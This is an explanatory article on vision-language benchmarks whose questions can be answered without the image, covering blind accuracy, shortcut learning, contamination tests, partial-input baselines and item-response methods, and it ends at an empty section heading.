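# Benchmark questions that can be answered without looking at the input

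## How a question can be answered without its input

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, which researchers use to measure what an AI model can do and to compare models. In many benchmarks, every question comes with an input such as a photograph, chart, video or sound recording. Many of these questions aren't hard to answer without the input, so the score is a less reliable measure of how well a model uses it than people assume. A model can often choose the correct answer without seeing an image because language models contain a lot of knowledge about the world, question writers give hints in their wording, and some answers are more common than others.

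### Items, scores and blind tests

An item is one question together with its input, its correct answer and any answer options. In the multiple-choice format, the model replies with a letter, a program compares the letter with the answer key, and accuracy is the share of items that match. When a reply contains no recognisable letter, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?*, count it as wrong, whereas Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, substitute an option picked at random. Counting such replies as wrong gives a lower score to a model that refuses to answer because the image is missing. Some items ask for a number instead, and an estimate earns partial credit according to how close it is to the correct answer.

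Picking at random among four options gives an accuracy of 25% on average, which is called chance accuracy. To find out what the input adds, researchers run a blind test, in which the model gets the question and the options but not the input. The share of items it answers correctly is its blind accuracy. The input gain is its accuracy with the input minus its blind accuracy.

Lee and colleagues report the following figures for GLM-5.2, a text-only model that they fitted with a vision component. On MMMU, a collection of college-level exam questions with figures, chance accuracy was 26.4%. GLM-5.2 scored 63.6% blind and 71.4% with the images, an input gain of 7.8 points. On the single-image tasks of BLINK, a benchmark of visual perception, it scored 41.7% blind, less than a point from chance, and 50.9% with the images, an input gain of 9.2 points. The images therefore helped about as much on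 both benchmarks, and the 20-point difference between the two scores with images was already present in the blind scores.

### How a language model takes in an image

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers. To make such a model accept pictures, engineers turn the picture into vectors of the same kind. In the design that Lee and colleagues use, a vision encoder (a network already trained on images) divides the picture into patches and produces a vector for each. A small network called a projector converts those vectors into the format of the language model's own token vectors. The language model then receives the converted patches alongside the question and processes them exactly as if they were words. Writing x for the image, q for the question, Z for the converted patches and f for the language model,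 the probability of an answer a is

p(a | x, q) = f(a | Z, q).

The function f does not require Z. Without Z, it becomes f(a | q), an ordinary language model with an ordinary question, which will usually produce an answer. The language model is also by far the largest part of this system, with 743 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), compared with about 400 million in the encoder and 50 million in the projector. Lee and colleagues trained only the projector, so the language model that answered the visual questions was unchanged from the one its developers had built without vision.

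Most developers go further than that. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a model with the same three modules but longer training. The team first trained the projector alone on about 67 billion tokens, then trained all three modules together on roughly two trillion more, including text-only data to preserve the model's language skills. Some newer models learn language and vision together, instead of having vision added to an existing language model. According to *Ovis-Embedding* (2026), Qwen3.5 learned natively from interleaved text, images and video. Its training data still includes text, though, so it can also answer from text alone.

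A model that can answer a question without the image may still use the image when it has one. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Mirage* why it might not. People have memorised far less than a model has, so they would naturally answer a question about a picture by looking at it. Training rewards a model for predicting the correct next token however it does so, and using prior knowledge may be easier than using the image. They offer this as a hypothesis and did not trace the mechanism inside the models.

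### A refrigerator, a sidewalk and the Krebs cycle

VSI-Bench, a benchmark on videos of rooms, has a category of questions about the size of objects. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which audits benchmarks with text-only models, gives the example "How tall is the refrigerator?" The answer is supposed to come from the video, but refrigerators come in a narrow range of heights, and a model that has read enough product descriptions can name a typical one. Since a near miss earns partial credit, the typical height will score reasonably well on most refrigerators, even if the model never sees the video.

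Zhang and colleagues, whose study sorts items by the evidence they require, discuss an item that asks for the colour of the sidewalk in a photograph. The options are blue, green, gray and brown, and the correct answer is gray. A brown sidewalk is possible, but gray is far likelier from the text alone because most sidewalks are gray. An item's answer prior is how likely each answer is before anyone has seen the input, and here the prior favours the right answer. Five people answered the item without the photograph, and a majority got it right. Another group saw the photograph and the four colours but not the question, and they answered without a majority choosing correctly. The photograph also shows green plants and blue clothing, so they couldn't tell which colour to pick.

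The biochemistry question, from MMMU, asks which pathway is involved in producing oxaloacetate. The options include the Calvin cycle, glycolysis and the Krebs cycle. A biochemistry student will know that oxaloacetate is a central intermediate of the Krebs cycle. The accompanying image shows the general structure of an amino acid, which doesn't help in choosing between the options.

*GeoPID* (2026), a study of visual information in vision-language models, labels the last two cases differently. A question is "text-sufficient" if a reader of the text alone would confidently choose the correct option, as with oxaloacetate, and "text-prior" if that reader would only lean towards it, as with the sidewalk. Its other labels cover questions that depend on observing the image and questions that need the image combined with substantive information in the text.

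### Questions that need knowledge and the image

Many good visual questions require a lot of knowledge. Needing knowledge is a problem only when the text alone is enough to identify which fact to retrieve, because a model can then answer without the image.

In *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2024) give the example of a map question that asks "What is the capital of Nebraska?" The map is unnecessary because the question names the state. They propose asking for the capital of the highlighted area instead, so that anyone answering has to identify Nebraska from the map as well as know that its capital is Lincoln.

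An MMMU item that Zhang and colleagues describe already has this form. It shows a graph of a nerve cell's voltage with numbered points and asks which of them represents the resting potential. Answering it requires both the graph and knowledge of what a resting potential is. Zhang and colleagues also found items that can be answered from either the question or the image. One asks for the capital of Wyoming and comes with a map that highlights Wyoming. People answered it correctly from the text alone, and also from the map and the list of cities without the question. When a model is given all of these and gets the item right, its answer doesn't show which source it used.

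Whole subjects seem to differ in the same way. On MMMU's accounting questions, Lee and colleagues found that adding the images raised GLM-5.2's score from 36.7% to 56.7%, because the figures contain data that the questions don't repeat. In art, the score fell from 63.3% without images to 56.7% with them. MMMU's validation set has about 30 questions per subject, so the rise in accounting is six questions, while the fall in art is only two and could easily be noise.

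### Shortcut learning

The general idea is older than vision-language models. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. Their toy example is a network trained to tell stars from moons, using pictures in which the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout. When the shapes were in other positions, it did no better than random guessing, because it had learned location and ignored shape.

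A test set drawn from the same source as the training set can't reveal whether a model sorts by location or by shape, because both rules give identical scores on it. Only a test on which the two rules give different answers can show which one the model uses. The same problem occurs outside toy examples. A network that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and based its predictions largely on that hospital's rate of pneumonia. Geirhos and colleagues also describe rats that seemed to distinguish colours in a maze but were smelling the paint. They conclude that researchers should distinguish a dataset from the ability it is meant to test, and should not credit a model with that ability if a shortcut explains the score.

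The oxaloacetate item fits this definition only loosely. A model that connects oxaloacetate with the Krebs cycle has learned something true that will hold in any other test. The rule "gray for sidewalks" is nearly as reliable. These count as shortcuts because the benchmark's designers set out to measure the use of images, and the fault lies more with the item than with the model. Brown and colleagues therefore use a broader definition, under which any pattern that makes the image redundant in a test of visual understanding is a shortcut, wherever it came from.

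### Four routes to a correct blind answer

A knowledge shortcut reaches the answer through facts or common sense that the model learned in pretraining, its initial training on large amounts of text. The refrigerator and Krebs cycle examples both use this shortcut. It also works on questions whose wording contains the answer, such as "What is the shape of the round dirt circle?", which Chen and colleagues found in an existing benchmark. *Watch Before You Answer* (2026) gives a subtler example from a set of video questions. When asked how a cookie changes after being decorated, a model can choose "It becomes more colorful" based on the word "decorated".

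If models answer blind questions from knowledge, blind accuracy should rise with the size of the language model, since larger models retain more facts. Brown and colleagues compared three sizes of one vision-language model, LLaVA-OneVision. Its blind scores rose with size on MMMU but stayed flat on VSI-Bench. On MMMU, enlarging the language model improved scores more than providing the images did. This is decent but not conclusive evidence that knowledge explains the blind scores on MMMU, because a larger model can also memorise more test items that have leaked into its training data.

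A statistical shortcut uses regularities in the benchmark's own questions, options or answer key. For example, a program that always answered "2" would get more than half of the counting questions in VSI-Bench right. In CV-Bench, another visual benchmark, some questions ask which of two objects is closer to the camera. Books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 questions that mention them, while a bookcase is the closer object in none of the 42 that mention one. Nobody could predict this pattern from general knowledge about books. Two signs of a statistical shortcut are a lopsided answer key and a text-only model that does poorly at first but much better after training on other items from the same benchmark.

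Researchers disagree somewhat about how much statistical shortcuts matter for current models. In *TopoPerception*, Zhou, Zheng and Zhao (2025) distinguish them from semantic shortcuts, which a reader can spot in a single item without knowing the rest of the benchmark. They argue that vision-language benchmarks mostly suffer from the semantic kind, because models usually take these tests without having trained on them. Brown and colleagues point out that a model can learn the statistical regularities without seeing the test, by training on questions generated from the same templates. Zhou and colleagues' argument is sound for a model that has had no such training, but outsiders often can't check this because many developers don't disclose their training data.

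Contamination means that benchmark items or their answers were in the training data. Chen and colleagues look for it by comparing a vision-language model's score without images to the score of its underlying language model. Both models get the same text, so a large advantage must come from the multimodal training. Sphinx-X-MoE scored 43.6% on MMMU without images, while its underlying language model, Mixtral-8x7B, scored 25.7%. However, Mixtral's score rose to 35.1% when the researchers added two worked examples to the prompt to reduce refusals and align the answer format. About half of the gap may therefore have a cause other than leaked items.

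Changing the image gives a cleaner sign of contamination than removing it. In *Contamination Detection for VLMs using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbations*, Park, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained models on test items and then altered the pictures so that a different option became correct, for example by replacing the number on a speed-limit sign. They used items from MMStar, a benchmark that Chen and colleagues had filtered to require images. One model that had not been trained on the items improved from 37.8% accuracy on the originals to 69.3% on the altered versions, which were if anything easier. After three rounds of training on the original items, the same model instead fell from 54.3% to 38.2%. The blind test, which removes the image, can miss contamination. A version trained on the same items with a different method had a blind accuracy of 8.7%, lower than the 19.4% of the model that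 had never seen them. It may have memorised the answers together with the pictures and so need the pictures to recall them.

Finally, a model can answer correctly by luck. On 1,000 items with four options, random picking gives about 250 correct answers, and in 95% of cases between roughly 223 and 277. The probabilities a model assigns to the options can help identify a lucky guess on a single item. In an example from *Seeing is Believing* (2026), a model without the image gave its four options nearly equal probabilities (28.3%, 24.1%, 26.8% and 20.8%) and happened to be right. Repeating the question helps more. *CaptionQA* (2025) put each question to a text-only model ten times with the options in random order, and discarded the question if the model was right more often than a threshold slightly above chance. Random guessing among four options has a 25% chance of being right on a single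 try, but only about an 8% chance of being right at least five times in ten. Shuffling the options also removes any benefit from habitually choosing A.

A model may be able to answer the same question by several of these routes. If a blind model gives a good height for the refrigerator, it may know how tall refrigerators are, have learned the average from similar training questions, or have been trained on this exact question, and the answer alone does not show which. Experiments on whole benchmarks have the same problem. Asadi and colleagues found that merely mentioning a dataset's name in the prompt raised models' accuracy significantly. They attribute this both to learned patterns in how the datasets are built and to leaked test items, but the result does not show how much each contributed.

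## What accuracy without the input shows, and what it does not

Researchers have based several measures on blind accuracy. These are easy to compute, but people can read too much into them because a blind test shows what a model can do without the input, while most people want to know what it does when it has the input.

### Input gain, mirage score and exploitability

Write F for a model's accuracy with the input, B for its blind accuracy and c for chance accuracy, so that the input gain is F − B. Asadi and colleagues divide instead of subtracting. Their "mirage score" is

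M = B / F,

the fraction of a model's normal accuracy that remains when the input is gone. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Video-Index*, an audit of video benchmarks, define a measure that describes the benchmark and not any one model. They give the test to a set of "attackers", which are models or simple programs that see only part of each item. Exploitability is the best attacker's accuracy minus chance:

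ε = max(B₁, B₂, …) − c.

The residual, F − c − ε, is the part of a model's score above the strongest shortcut tested. Chance cancels out, so the residual is F minus the best attacker's accuracy. It equals the input gain if the best attacker is the same model run blind, and it is smaller if another attacker does better. A benchmark counts as broken if the best attacker comes within five points of a reference model that gets the full input.

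Asadi and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1 on 1,730 four-option questions from MMMU-Pro, a harder version of MMMU. It answered 829 correctly (47.9%) without the images and scored 76.0% with them. The input gain is 28.1 points and the mirage score is 63%, which could be read as meaning that nearly two thirds of the performance had nothing to do with vision.

Random picking earns 25% on this test, though, with or without images. Subtracting 25 from both scores leaves 22.9 points blind and 51.0 points with images, and the ratio falls to 45%. (This correction is calculated here from the published figures and is not a result from the paper.) For some models, it also reverses a comparison that Asadi and colleagues emphasise. They report that, for every model and benchmark they tested, blind accuracy was larger than the accuracy the images added. GPT-5.1's raw scores on MMMU-Pro fit that pattern,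 with 47.9 points blind and 28.1 added by the images. After the correction, its blind score is 22.9, which is less than the images add. The order also reverses for Gemini-3-Pro (19.6 blind, 36.4 added by the images), but not for Gemini-2.5-Pro (24.6 blind, 18.4 added).

The ratio is most misleading on yes/no questions, where random guessing gives 50% accuracy. A model that answered every question correctly with the image and guessed without it would still have a mirage score of 50%, while a model that guessed in both cases would have a score of 100%. VQA-RAD, a radiology benchmark in the same study, consists of 430 yes/no questions, so its ratio needs the correction more than MMMU-Pro's.

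Input gain has a different weakness because it is a net figure. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), a study of models that judge where an AI agent went wrong, notes that a difference between two accuracies equals the gains minus the losses. GPT-5.1's gain of 28.1 points on MMMU-Pro is about 486 questions. Adding the images may have corrected 486 answers and spoiled none, or corrected 586 and spoiled 100. The net figure is therefore the minimum number of questions that went from wrong to right, though some of those changes will be noise, since a model can answer the same question differently on two tries.

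Blind accuracy also depends on the prompt. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, it scored lower in most categories than when they left the image out without saying so. A low blind score may therefore be due more to the model's caution than to the soundness of the benchmark.

### Whether using priors is cheating

On a strict view, a model's score on a visual benchmark is not evidence of visual understanding if the model can also answer the questions without the images. Asadi and colleagues come fairly close to this view. They argue that people built these benchmarks specifically to measure visual understanding, and that a model with no image should ask for one. But they also say they do not claim that models never use images, or that every high score is invalid.

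The opposing view is that a rational reasoner should use priors. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an answer a, given an image x and a question q, is

p(a | x, q) ∝ p(x | a, q) × p(a | q).

The last factor is the answer prior. Anyone looking at a blurry photograph of a sidewalk should lean towards gray, and a model that didn't would perform worse. Some benchmarks are also meant to test knowledge. Song and colleagues accept that these could be exempt from text-only attacks, although they ran the attacks on every benchmark. Zhang and colleagues say that items answerable from text are weak evidence that a model uses vision but may still be valid for other purposes.

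The argument from rationality is right that models should use priors, but it doesn't make the score a valid measure of whether they use the image. Bayes' rule combines a prior with the evidence from the image, and a blind test measures only the prior. Suppose that nine sidewalks in ten are gray and the tenth is brown, and that a clear photograph is 99 times as likely if the sidewalk is brown as if it is gray. The odds for brown are then 99 × 1 to 1 × 9, or 11 to 1, and a rational model will answer "brown". A model that ignores the photograph will answer "gray". The two models disagree on only one sidewalk in ten, so an ordinary collection of sidewalk photographs will barely distinguish them, and the second will score 90%. Relying on a prior is rational only if the model changes its answer when the image is clear, which is what the benchmark was supposed to test. The argument is weaker still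 for statistical shortcuts such as "books are closer to the camera", a prior that is useful in CV-Bench and probably nowhere else.

The strict view also goes too far. A score is evidence of vision to the extent that a model without vision couldn't have achieved it. The best blind result on MMMU-Pro among the three models above was Gemini-2.5-Pro's 49.6%, so a score of 50% with the images would be almost no evidence of vision. GPT-5.1's 76.0% is 26.4 points above that blind result, which is hard to explain unless the images helped. But the 76% shouldn't be read as the share of questions that it answered by looking at the images.

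Much of the disagreement goes away once it is clear what a benchmark is claimed to measure. If a hospital only wants a system that answers correctly on cases like those in the test, priors are useful, provided that the hospital's own patients have similar rates of disease. That assumption failed for the pneumonia network. A hospital that wants to know whether the system can read a scan should look at the residual. Song and colleagues similarly argue that whether an item is admissible depends on what the benchmark is claimed to measure and on which shortcuts its designers have tested.

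### Why blind success does not prove that a model ignores the input

Researchers had this argument about text before images. In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. The best-known dataset, SNLI, has 570,000 such pairs. Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses, and their habits left clues to the answer, so a model trained on the hypotheses alone does far better than chance. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2020), a survey of weaknesses in these datasets, says such results suggest that models learn to exploit the clues.

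Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested that inference. Their hypothesis-only model scored 70% on SNLI, against 91% for the same kind of model trained on both sentences. They picked 300 items that either the hypothesis-only model or a simple word-counting model had answered correctly, left the hypothesis unchanged, and rewrote the premise so that a different label became correct. In one item, the original premise was that a little girl is walking an ox in a lush green field, and the hypothesis was that she is riding her ox in a desert. In the new premise the ox carries her through the Sahara, so the label changes from contradiction to entailment. They did the same with 300 items from a related dataset, in which an extra sentence makes a hypothesis more or less likely.

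A model that relied on the unedited sentence would mostly repeat the old label and be wrong. The model trained on full inputs was right on about 73% of the edited SNLI items and 75% of the others. It had learned to use the context, even though its training data offered a shortcut. But when an edit changed the label from neutral to entailment, accuracy was only 42%, not far above the 33% expected from random guessing.

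Srikanth and Rudinger explain the result with a thought experiment. A person who has to learn a task from examples with the context missing can only learn to use clues in what remains. Given the complete examples, the same person may well learn to do the task properly. A partial-input baseline is a separate model trained on different inputs, so its success suggests that the full model might rely on the same clues but doesn't show that it does.

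Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) got more mixed results in a larger follow-up, *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, which covered ten datasets. They replaced one part of each item with the same part of another item chosen at random, and counted how often the model changed its answer. A model that uses the premise should usually change its answer when the new premise is about something else.

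On MNLI, another inference dataset, hypothesis-only models reached 61.7%, against 35.4% for always giving the most common label. Full models changed their answers in only 47% to 82% of cases, which means many of them relied on the hypothesis. Partial-input models also did very well on SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension dataset, but the full models there changed their answers at least 97% of the time, so they hardly relied on the partial input alone.

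Accuracy was no better as a guide to how a model uses the input. Elazar and colleagues trained T5-large on MNLI with and without extra examples that had swapped premises. Both versions scored 89.3% on the normal test, but when the premise changed, the version trained without the extra examples changed its answer 71.5% of the time, compared with 99.7% for the version trained with them.

They also ran the test on VQA v2, a dataset of questions about everyday photographs. Replacing the question changed the answers of two vision-language models about 89% of the time, while replacing the image changed them only about 64% of the time. By the paper's own measure, this means the models attended more to the question than to the image, although the paper describes the result as greater attention to images. In a hand check of 25 swapped images, the old answer was still correct for four, mostly yes/no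 questions to which the answer was still no. Such cases probably account for some of the gap, but not all of it.

Swapping an input gives a result that is easier to interpret than removing it. If a model gives the same answer after part of its input is removed, it may never have used that part, or it may be reacting oddly to a kind of input it never saw in training. Blind tests of vision-language models have this ambiguity too, though it is less serious for models whose training included a lot of plain text. The swap test can still overstate a model's ability. Elazar and colleagues point out that a model that only checks whether two sentences share words would pass easily, because random pairs of sentences rarely share words.

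### Why blind failure does not prove that an item is clean

Benchmark designers often keep the questions that text-only models get wrong, treating those failures as proof that the questions are good. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) built datasets to show how this can go wrong.

They copied each SNLI item three times, gave the copies the three different labels, and replaced each premise with the name of its label. A hypothesis-only model sees the same sentence with three different answers and can't beat chance. A model that sees both sentences can read the answer off the premise and score 100% without understanding anything. A premise-only model would expose this trick, so they built a version that it can't expose either. They put one code word in the premise (A, C or E) and one in the hypothesis (B, D or F), and let the pair determine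 the label:

| Premise | Hypothesis contains B | Hypothesis contains D | Hypothesis contains F |
|---|---|---|---|
| contains A | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| contains C | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
| contains E | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

Every row and every column contains each label once, so neither code word alone carries any information about the answer, but the two together determine it. Any test that removes one part of the input will therefore reveal no problem with this dataset.

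Real data has milder versions of the same problem. In the original SNLI, a hypothesis-only model scored 70.1%. When Feng and colleagues added the last noun of the premise to its input, accuracy rose to 74.6%. With that one extra word, the model solved about 15% of the items it had missed with the hypothesis alone. For one of these items, the hypothesis was "The young boy is crying" and the extra word was "camera". People near a camera in SNLI premises tend to be smiling, so the model correctly chose contradiction. Another example is less convincing. The word "train" helps the model conclude that a boy is playing with toys, but a toy train is some evidence for that.

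Visual questions can fail in the same way. Every model that can't see the scan might get a question about pneumonia wrong, yet a model that can see it might still answer from the hospital's metal token in the corner. If models fail without the image, that is some evidence that the image matters, but no evidence that they need the part of it that the designers had in mind.

Low accuracy without the input is also weak evidence if the models tested were weak. Song and colleagues call their exploitability figures lower bounds, since a stronger attacker may find a shortcut that theirs missed. Feng and colleagues cite SWAG, a multiple-choice dataset whose designers selected incorrect answers to fool a group of partial-input and other simple classifiers. BERT, a much stronger model, solved it easily when given the full input.

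### Redundant, unique and synergistic evidence

A blind test sorts items into two groups, those that a model can answer from the text and those that it can't. Partial information decomposition, a framework from information theory, makes finer distinctions. Let V be the image, T the text and Y the correct answer, and let I(V; Y) be the mutual information between image and answer, meaning how much seeing the image reduces uncertainty about the answer. The framework splits the information into four parts: R is available from either source, U_V from the image only, U_T from the text only, and S, the synergy, only from the two together. The parts satisfy

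I(V; Y) = R + U_V
I(T; Y) = R + U_T
I(V, T; Y) = R + U_V + U_T + S.

There are three equations and four unknowns, so measuring the three quantities on the left isn't enough to determine the unknowns. Estimating them also requires a definition of what counts as redundant.

Zhang and colleagues sort benchmark items along these lines. The Wyoming question is redundant, and so is one that asks which object in a picture has a green blanket on its back, with the options bicycle, car, horse and building. Only a horse has a back in the usual sense, and horses also dominate the picture. The sidewalk and Krebs cycle questions depend mainly on text. A question about what shoes a man is wearing depends mainly on the image, since the options (such as black leather boots or blue flip flops) are enough to show what to look for. A question about the colour of the chair next to a blue couch is synergistic,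 because the text specifies which chair and only the image shows its colour.

A blind test should catch the redundant and text-based items and miss the other two kinds. To separate redundant items from text-based ones, researchers also have to run the opposite test, with the image and options but no question. Items that depend mainly on the image are useful in a benchmark meant to measure vision, so a designer shouldn't keep only the synergistic items.

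Synergy doesn't guarantee quality either. In the code-word dataset above, each code word alone has no information about the label, and the pair has all of it, log₂ 3 or about 1.58 bits. The code words are therefore purely synergistic, even though the task can be solved with a lookup table.

### Item response models with each input on or off

Psychologists have a long-established way to separate the ability of test-takers from the difficulty of questions, called item response theory. In its common two-parameter form, the probability that test-taker i answers item j correctly is

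P = σ(a_j(θ_i − b_j)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here θ_i is ability, b_j is difficulty, and a_j is how sharply the item separates strong from weak test-takers. If ability equals difficulty, the probability of a correct answer is 50%. With a_j = 1 and ability two units above difficulty, it is 88%. A program finds the values of all three that best fit a table of right and wrong answers.

Uebayashi, Masui and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cross-Modal Reasoning Ability and Problem Characteristics with Multimodal Item Response Theory*, adapted this to images. Each model may take each question in four formats: image and text, image only, text only, and neither. Let v be 1 if the image is present and 0 if not, and let t do the same for the question text. In the simpler of their two versions, a model's ability becomes

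θ_i(v, t) = θ_base + v·θ_image + t·θ_text + v·t·θ_cross.

The last term applies only when both inputs are present, so it represents the ability to combine them. Difficulty has the same four components with the signs reversed, because each input makes the item easier. The fuller version, M3IRT, treats the components as separate dimensions.

They fitted the models to the answers of 24 vision-language models on three benchmarks. On MMMU, the top model had a high cross-modal ability, while the second and third ranked high more because of their text ability. To test whether the method could detect bad items, they doubled the size of each benchmark by adding fake questions, made by swapping images or text between items. When the method selected half of the enlarged MMMU pool, 24% of the selected questions were fake, compared with an expected 50% if chosen at random.

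Agreement with people was much poorer. Nine crowd workers answered 200 questions per benchmark in three formats, and Uebayashi and colleagues compared each item's cross-modal difficulty with how much having both inputs helped the workers. The rank correlation was 0.35 on SEED-Bench, a general test of image understanding, but under 0.1 on MMMU and about −0.15 on MathVista, a test of mathematics with figures. Even with both inputs, the workers got only 41% of the MMMU questions and 23% of the MathVista questions right, so those two comparisons are weak evidence of what the items require. They still show that a label fitted to models' answers describes the item for those models and may not hold for anyone else.

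### SRCoD and its comparison with human labels

In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues combined the two approaches in a method called SRCoD. It first estimates the redundant, unique and synergistic information in each item from the image, text and correct answer. An item response model like M3IRT then adjusts these estimates to fit the answers of 14 vision-language models in the four formats, giving confident estimates more weight than vague ones. The initial estimates are meant to help where answers alone are not enough. If no model in the pool can read a certain kind of chart, for example, the models' failures don't show what the item requires.

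The fitted model gives four probabilities of a correct answer for a typical model: p₀ with neither input, p_V with the image, p_T with the text and p_VT with both. SRCoD turns them into four scores:

redundant = min(p_V, p_T) − p₀
visual = p_V − max(p_T, p₀)
textual = p_T − max(p_V, p₀)
synergistic = p_VT − max(p_V, p_T).

It rescales these to add up to one and labels the item with the type that has the largest value. The rescaled values aren't shares of the evidence, since an item that models always solve with both inputs and never otherwise would get a synergistic value of only about 48%.

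The human labels are the most useful part of the study. For each of three benchmarks (MMMU, SEED-Bench and ScienceQA, a set of school science questions), Zhang and colleagues collected 1,000 items that at least two of three annotators could answer with the full input. Five people then answered each item without the image, and five answered it without the question. If at least three of the five were right, the remaining input counted as sufficient. The two results together determined which of the four labels an item received, and items on which both groups failed were labeled "synergistic". Agreement between annotators was moderate, with a kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.63 without the image and 0.56 without the question.

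The table shows how often each method matched the human label.

| Method | Average of three benchmarks | MMMU |
|---|---|---|
| Random label | 25.0% | 24.9% |
| Information estimate alone | 34.6% | 26.5% |
| Raw differences in accuracy | 41.5% | 50.3% |
| M3IRT | 55.8% | 48.6% |
| SRCoD | 61.3% | 54.8% |

SRCoD's average lead of 5.5 points over M3IRT is too large to be chance (the 95% interval runs from 4.0 to 6.9). Its labels also held up on models left out of the fitting. When all Qwen or all Ministral models were excluded, the items SRCoD labelled synergistic were still 11 to 23 points easier for those models with both inputs than with the better single one. But on MMMU, comparing raw accuracies did slightly better than M3IRT and came within five points of SRCoD, so the more complex methods help less there than they do on average.

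SRCoD still disagrees with the human label on nearly four items in ten, probably in part because some labels are wrong. If five people guess at random among four options, at least three will be right about 10% of the time. With two options, as in some ScienceQA items, at least three will be right half the time. In either case, the input is labelled sufficient even though nobody used it. The labels also depend on what the annotators know. A person who has never heard of oxaloacetate will find the Krebs cycle question impossible without help, but almost any current language model will find it easy. The human label may therefore be the wrong standard for predicting which items a model can answer without the image, and running the model without the image is a more direct test.

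## Tests with the image removed

A blind test of a released model needs no training and takes no more compute than an ordinary evaluation, so results exist for many benchmarks and most major model families. Scores without the images range from chance to within a point of the score with them.

### MMStar and Cambrian-1

A 2024 study by Chen and colleagues, which introduced MMStar, ran blind tests across many benchmarks. So did Cambrian-1, a 2024 open research project on vision-language models. Chen and colleagues also used the blind test to choose items for MMStar. They excluded candidates that language models answered correctly without the image and then chose the final set by hand, according to Brown and colleagues.

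At least one later model has done no better than chance on MMStar without the images. Brown and colleagues tested Qwen2-7B, a small text-only model, and it gave the correct option an average probability of 24.2%, compared with 25% for uniform guessing. Qwen2-7B has much less knowledge than current models, so a stronger one may do better. A score near chance also doesn't rule out patterns that a model could learn from the benchmark itself. On the multiple-choice questions of VSI-Bench, Qwen2-7B's figure was 25.5%, nearly the same as on MMStar, although VSI-Bench contains far more of these patterns.

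### Blind scores of recent models

*MMGist* (Yuan, Ruan et al., 2026) pooled 23,250 items from 18 benchmarks and gave them without images to five of the cheaper models from different companies, including GPT-5-Mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Each model answered each item eight times, giving 40 blind answers per item. Average blind accuracy was highest on AI2D, a set of questions about science diagrams, at 66.7%, and was 51.2% on MMMU. On 9,465 items (40.7% of the pool), more than half of the blind answers were correct, with the threshold raised to 80% for yes/no items.

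The MMMU figure is close to one from Brown and colleagues, who found that GPT-4o answered 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice questions correctly without the images. They counted refusals as wrong and limited answers to ten tokens, which left no room for reasoning. GLM-5.2, the much larger model to which Lee and colleagues added vision, scored 63.6% blind on the same benchmark, so a benchmark's blind accuracy can vary between evaluations.

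GPT-4o also had similar blind scores on Video-MME and CV-Bench, but only the Video-MME score was far above chance. It scored 46.6% on Video-MME, a set of four-option questions about videos, which is more than 20 points above chance. On CV-Bench it scored 44.8%, only 3 points above chance, because many of the questions have few options and chance accuracy is 41.8%.

Asadi and colleagues tested four stronger models (GPT-5.1, Gemini-2.5-Pro, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5) on six benchmarks. They report that the models kept 70–80% of their normal accuracy on average without the images or videos, and that the average for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%. For three of the models on three of the benchmarks, they also give the number of questions answered correctly without images. The blind accuracies below are these counts divided by the total number of questions. MicroVQA contains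 questions about microscope images, and MedXpertQA-MM contains expert-level medical questions with images.

| Benchmark | Model | Without images | With images | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 47.9% | 76.0% | 63% |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 49.6% | 68.0% | 73% |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini-3-Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% | 55% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 67% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 75% |
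| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini-3-Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 49% |
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 71% |
| MicroVQA | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 44.9% | 63.5% | 71% |
| MicroVQA | Gemini-3-Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 47% |

These blind scores are high, particularly on MMMU-Pro, whose designers began by removing the MMMU questions that text-only models of the time could answer. But the nine shares average 63%, which is lower than the headline suggests. Gemini-3-Pro kept only about half of its accuracy on these three benchmarks, so to average 70% over all six it would have to keep about 90% on the other three.

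The counts also contradict the claim that blind accuracy exceeded the accuracy added by the images in every case. Gemini-3-Pro scored 32.1% blind on MicroVQA, and the images added 36.7 points. On MedXpertQA-MM, it scored 37.9% blind, and the images added 39.9 points. The counts may come from a different run than the headline result. If not, the claim is wrong for these two pairs of model and benchmark, even before correcting for chance.

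Asadi and colleagues conclude that medical benchmarks are the most vulnerable to blind answering. The table gives little support for this, because the three models' average share is 63% on both MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM, and 64% on MMMU-Pro. Much of the medical benchmarks' lead probably comes from VQA-RAD, the radiology benchmark on which random guessing scores 50%.

### Larger language models and higher blind scores

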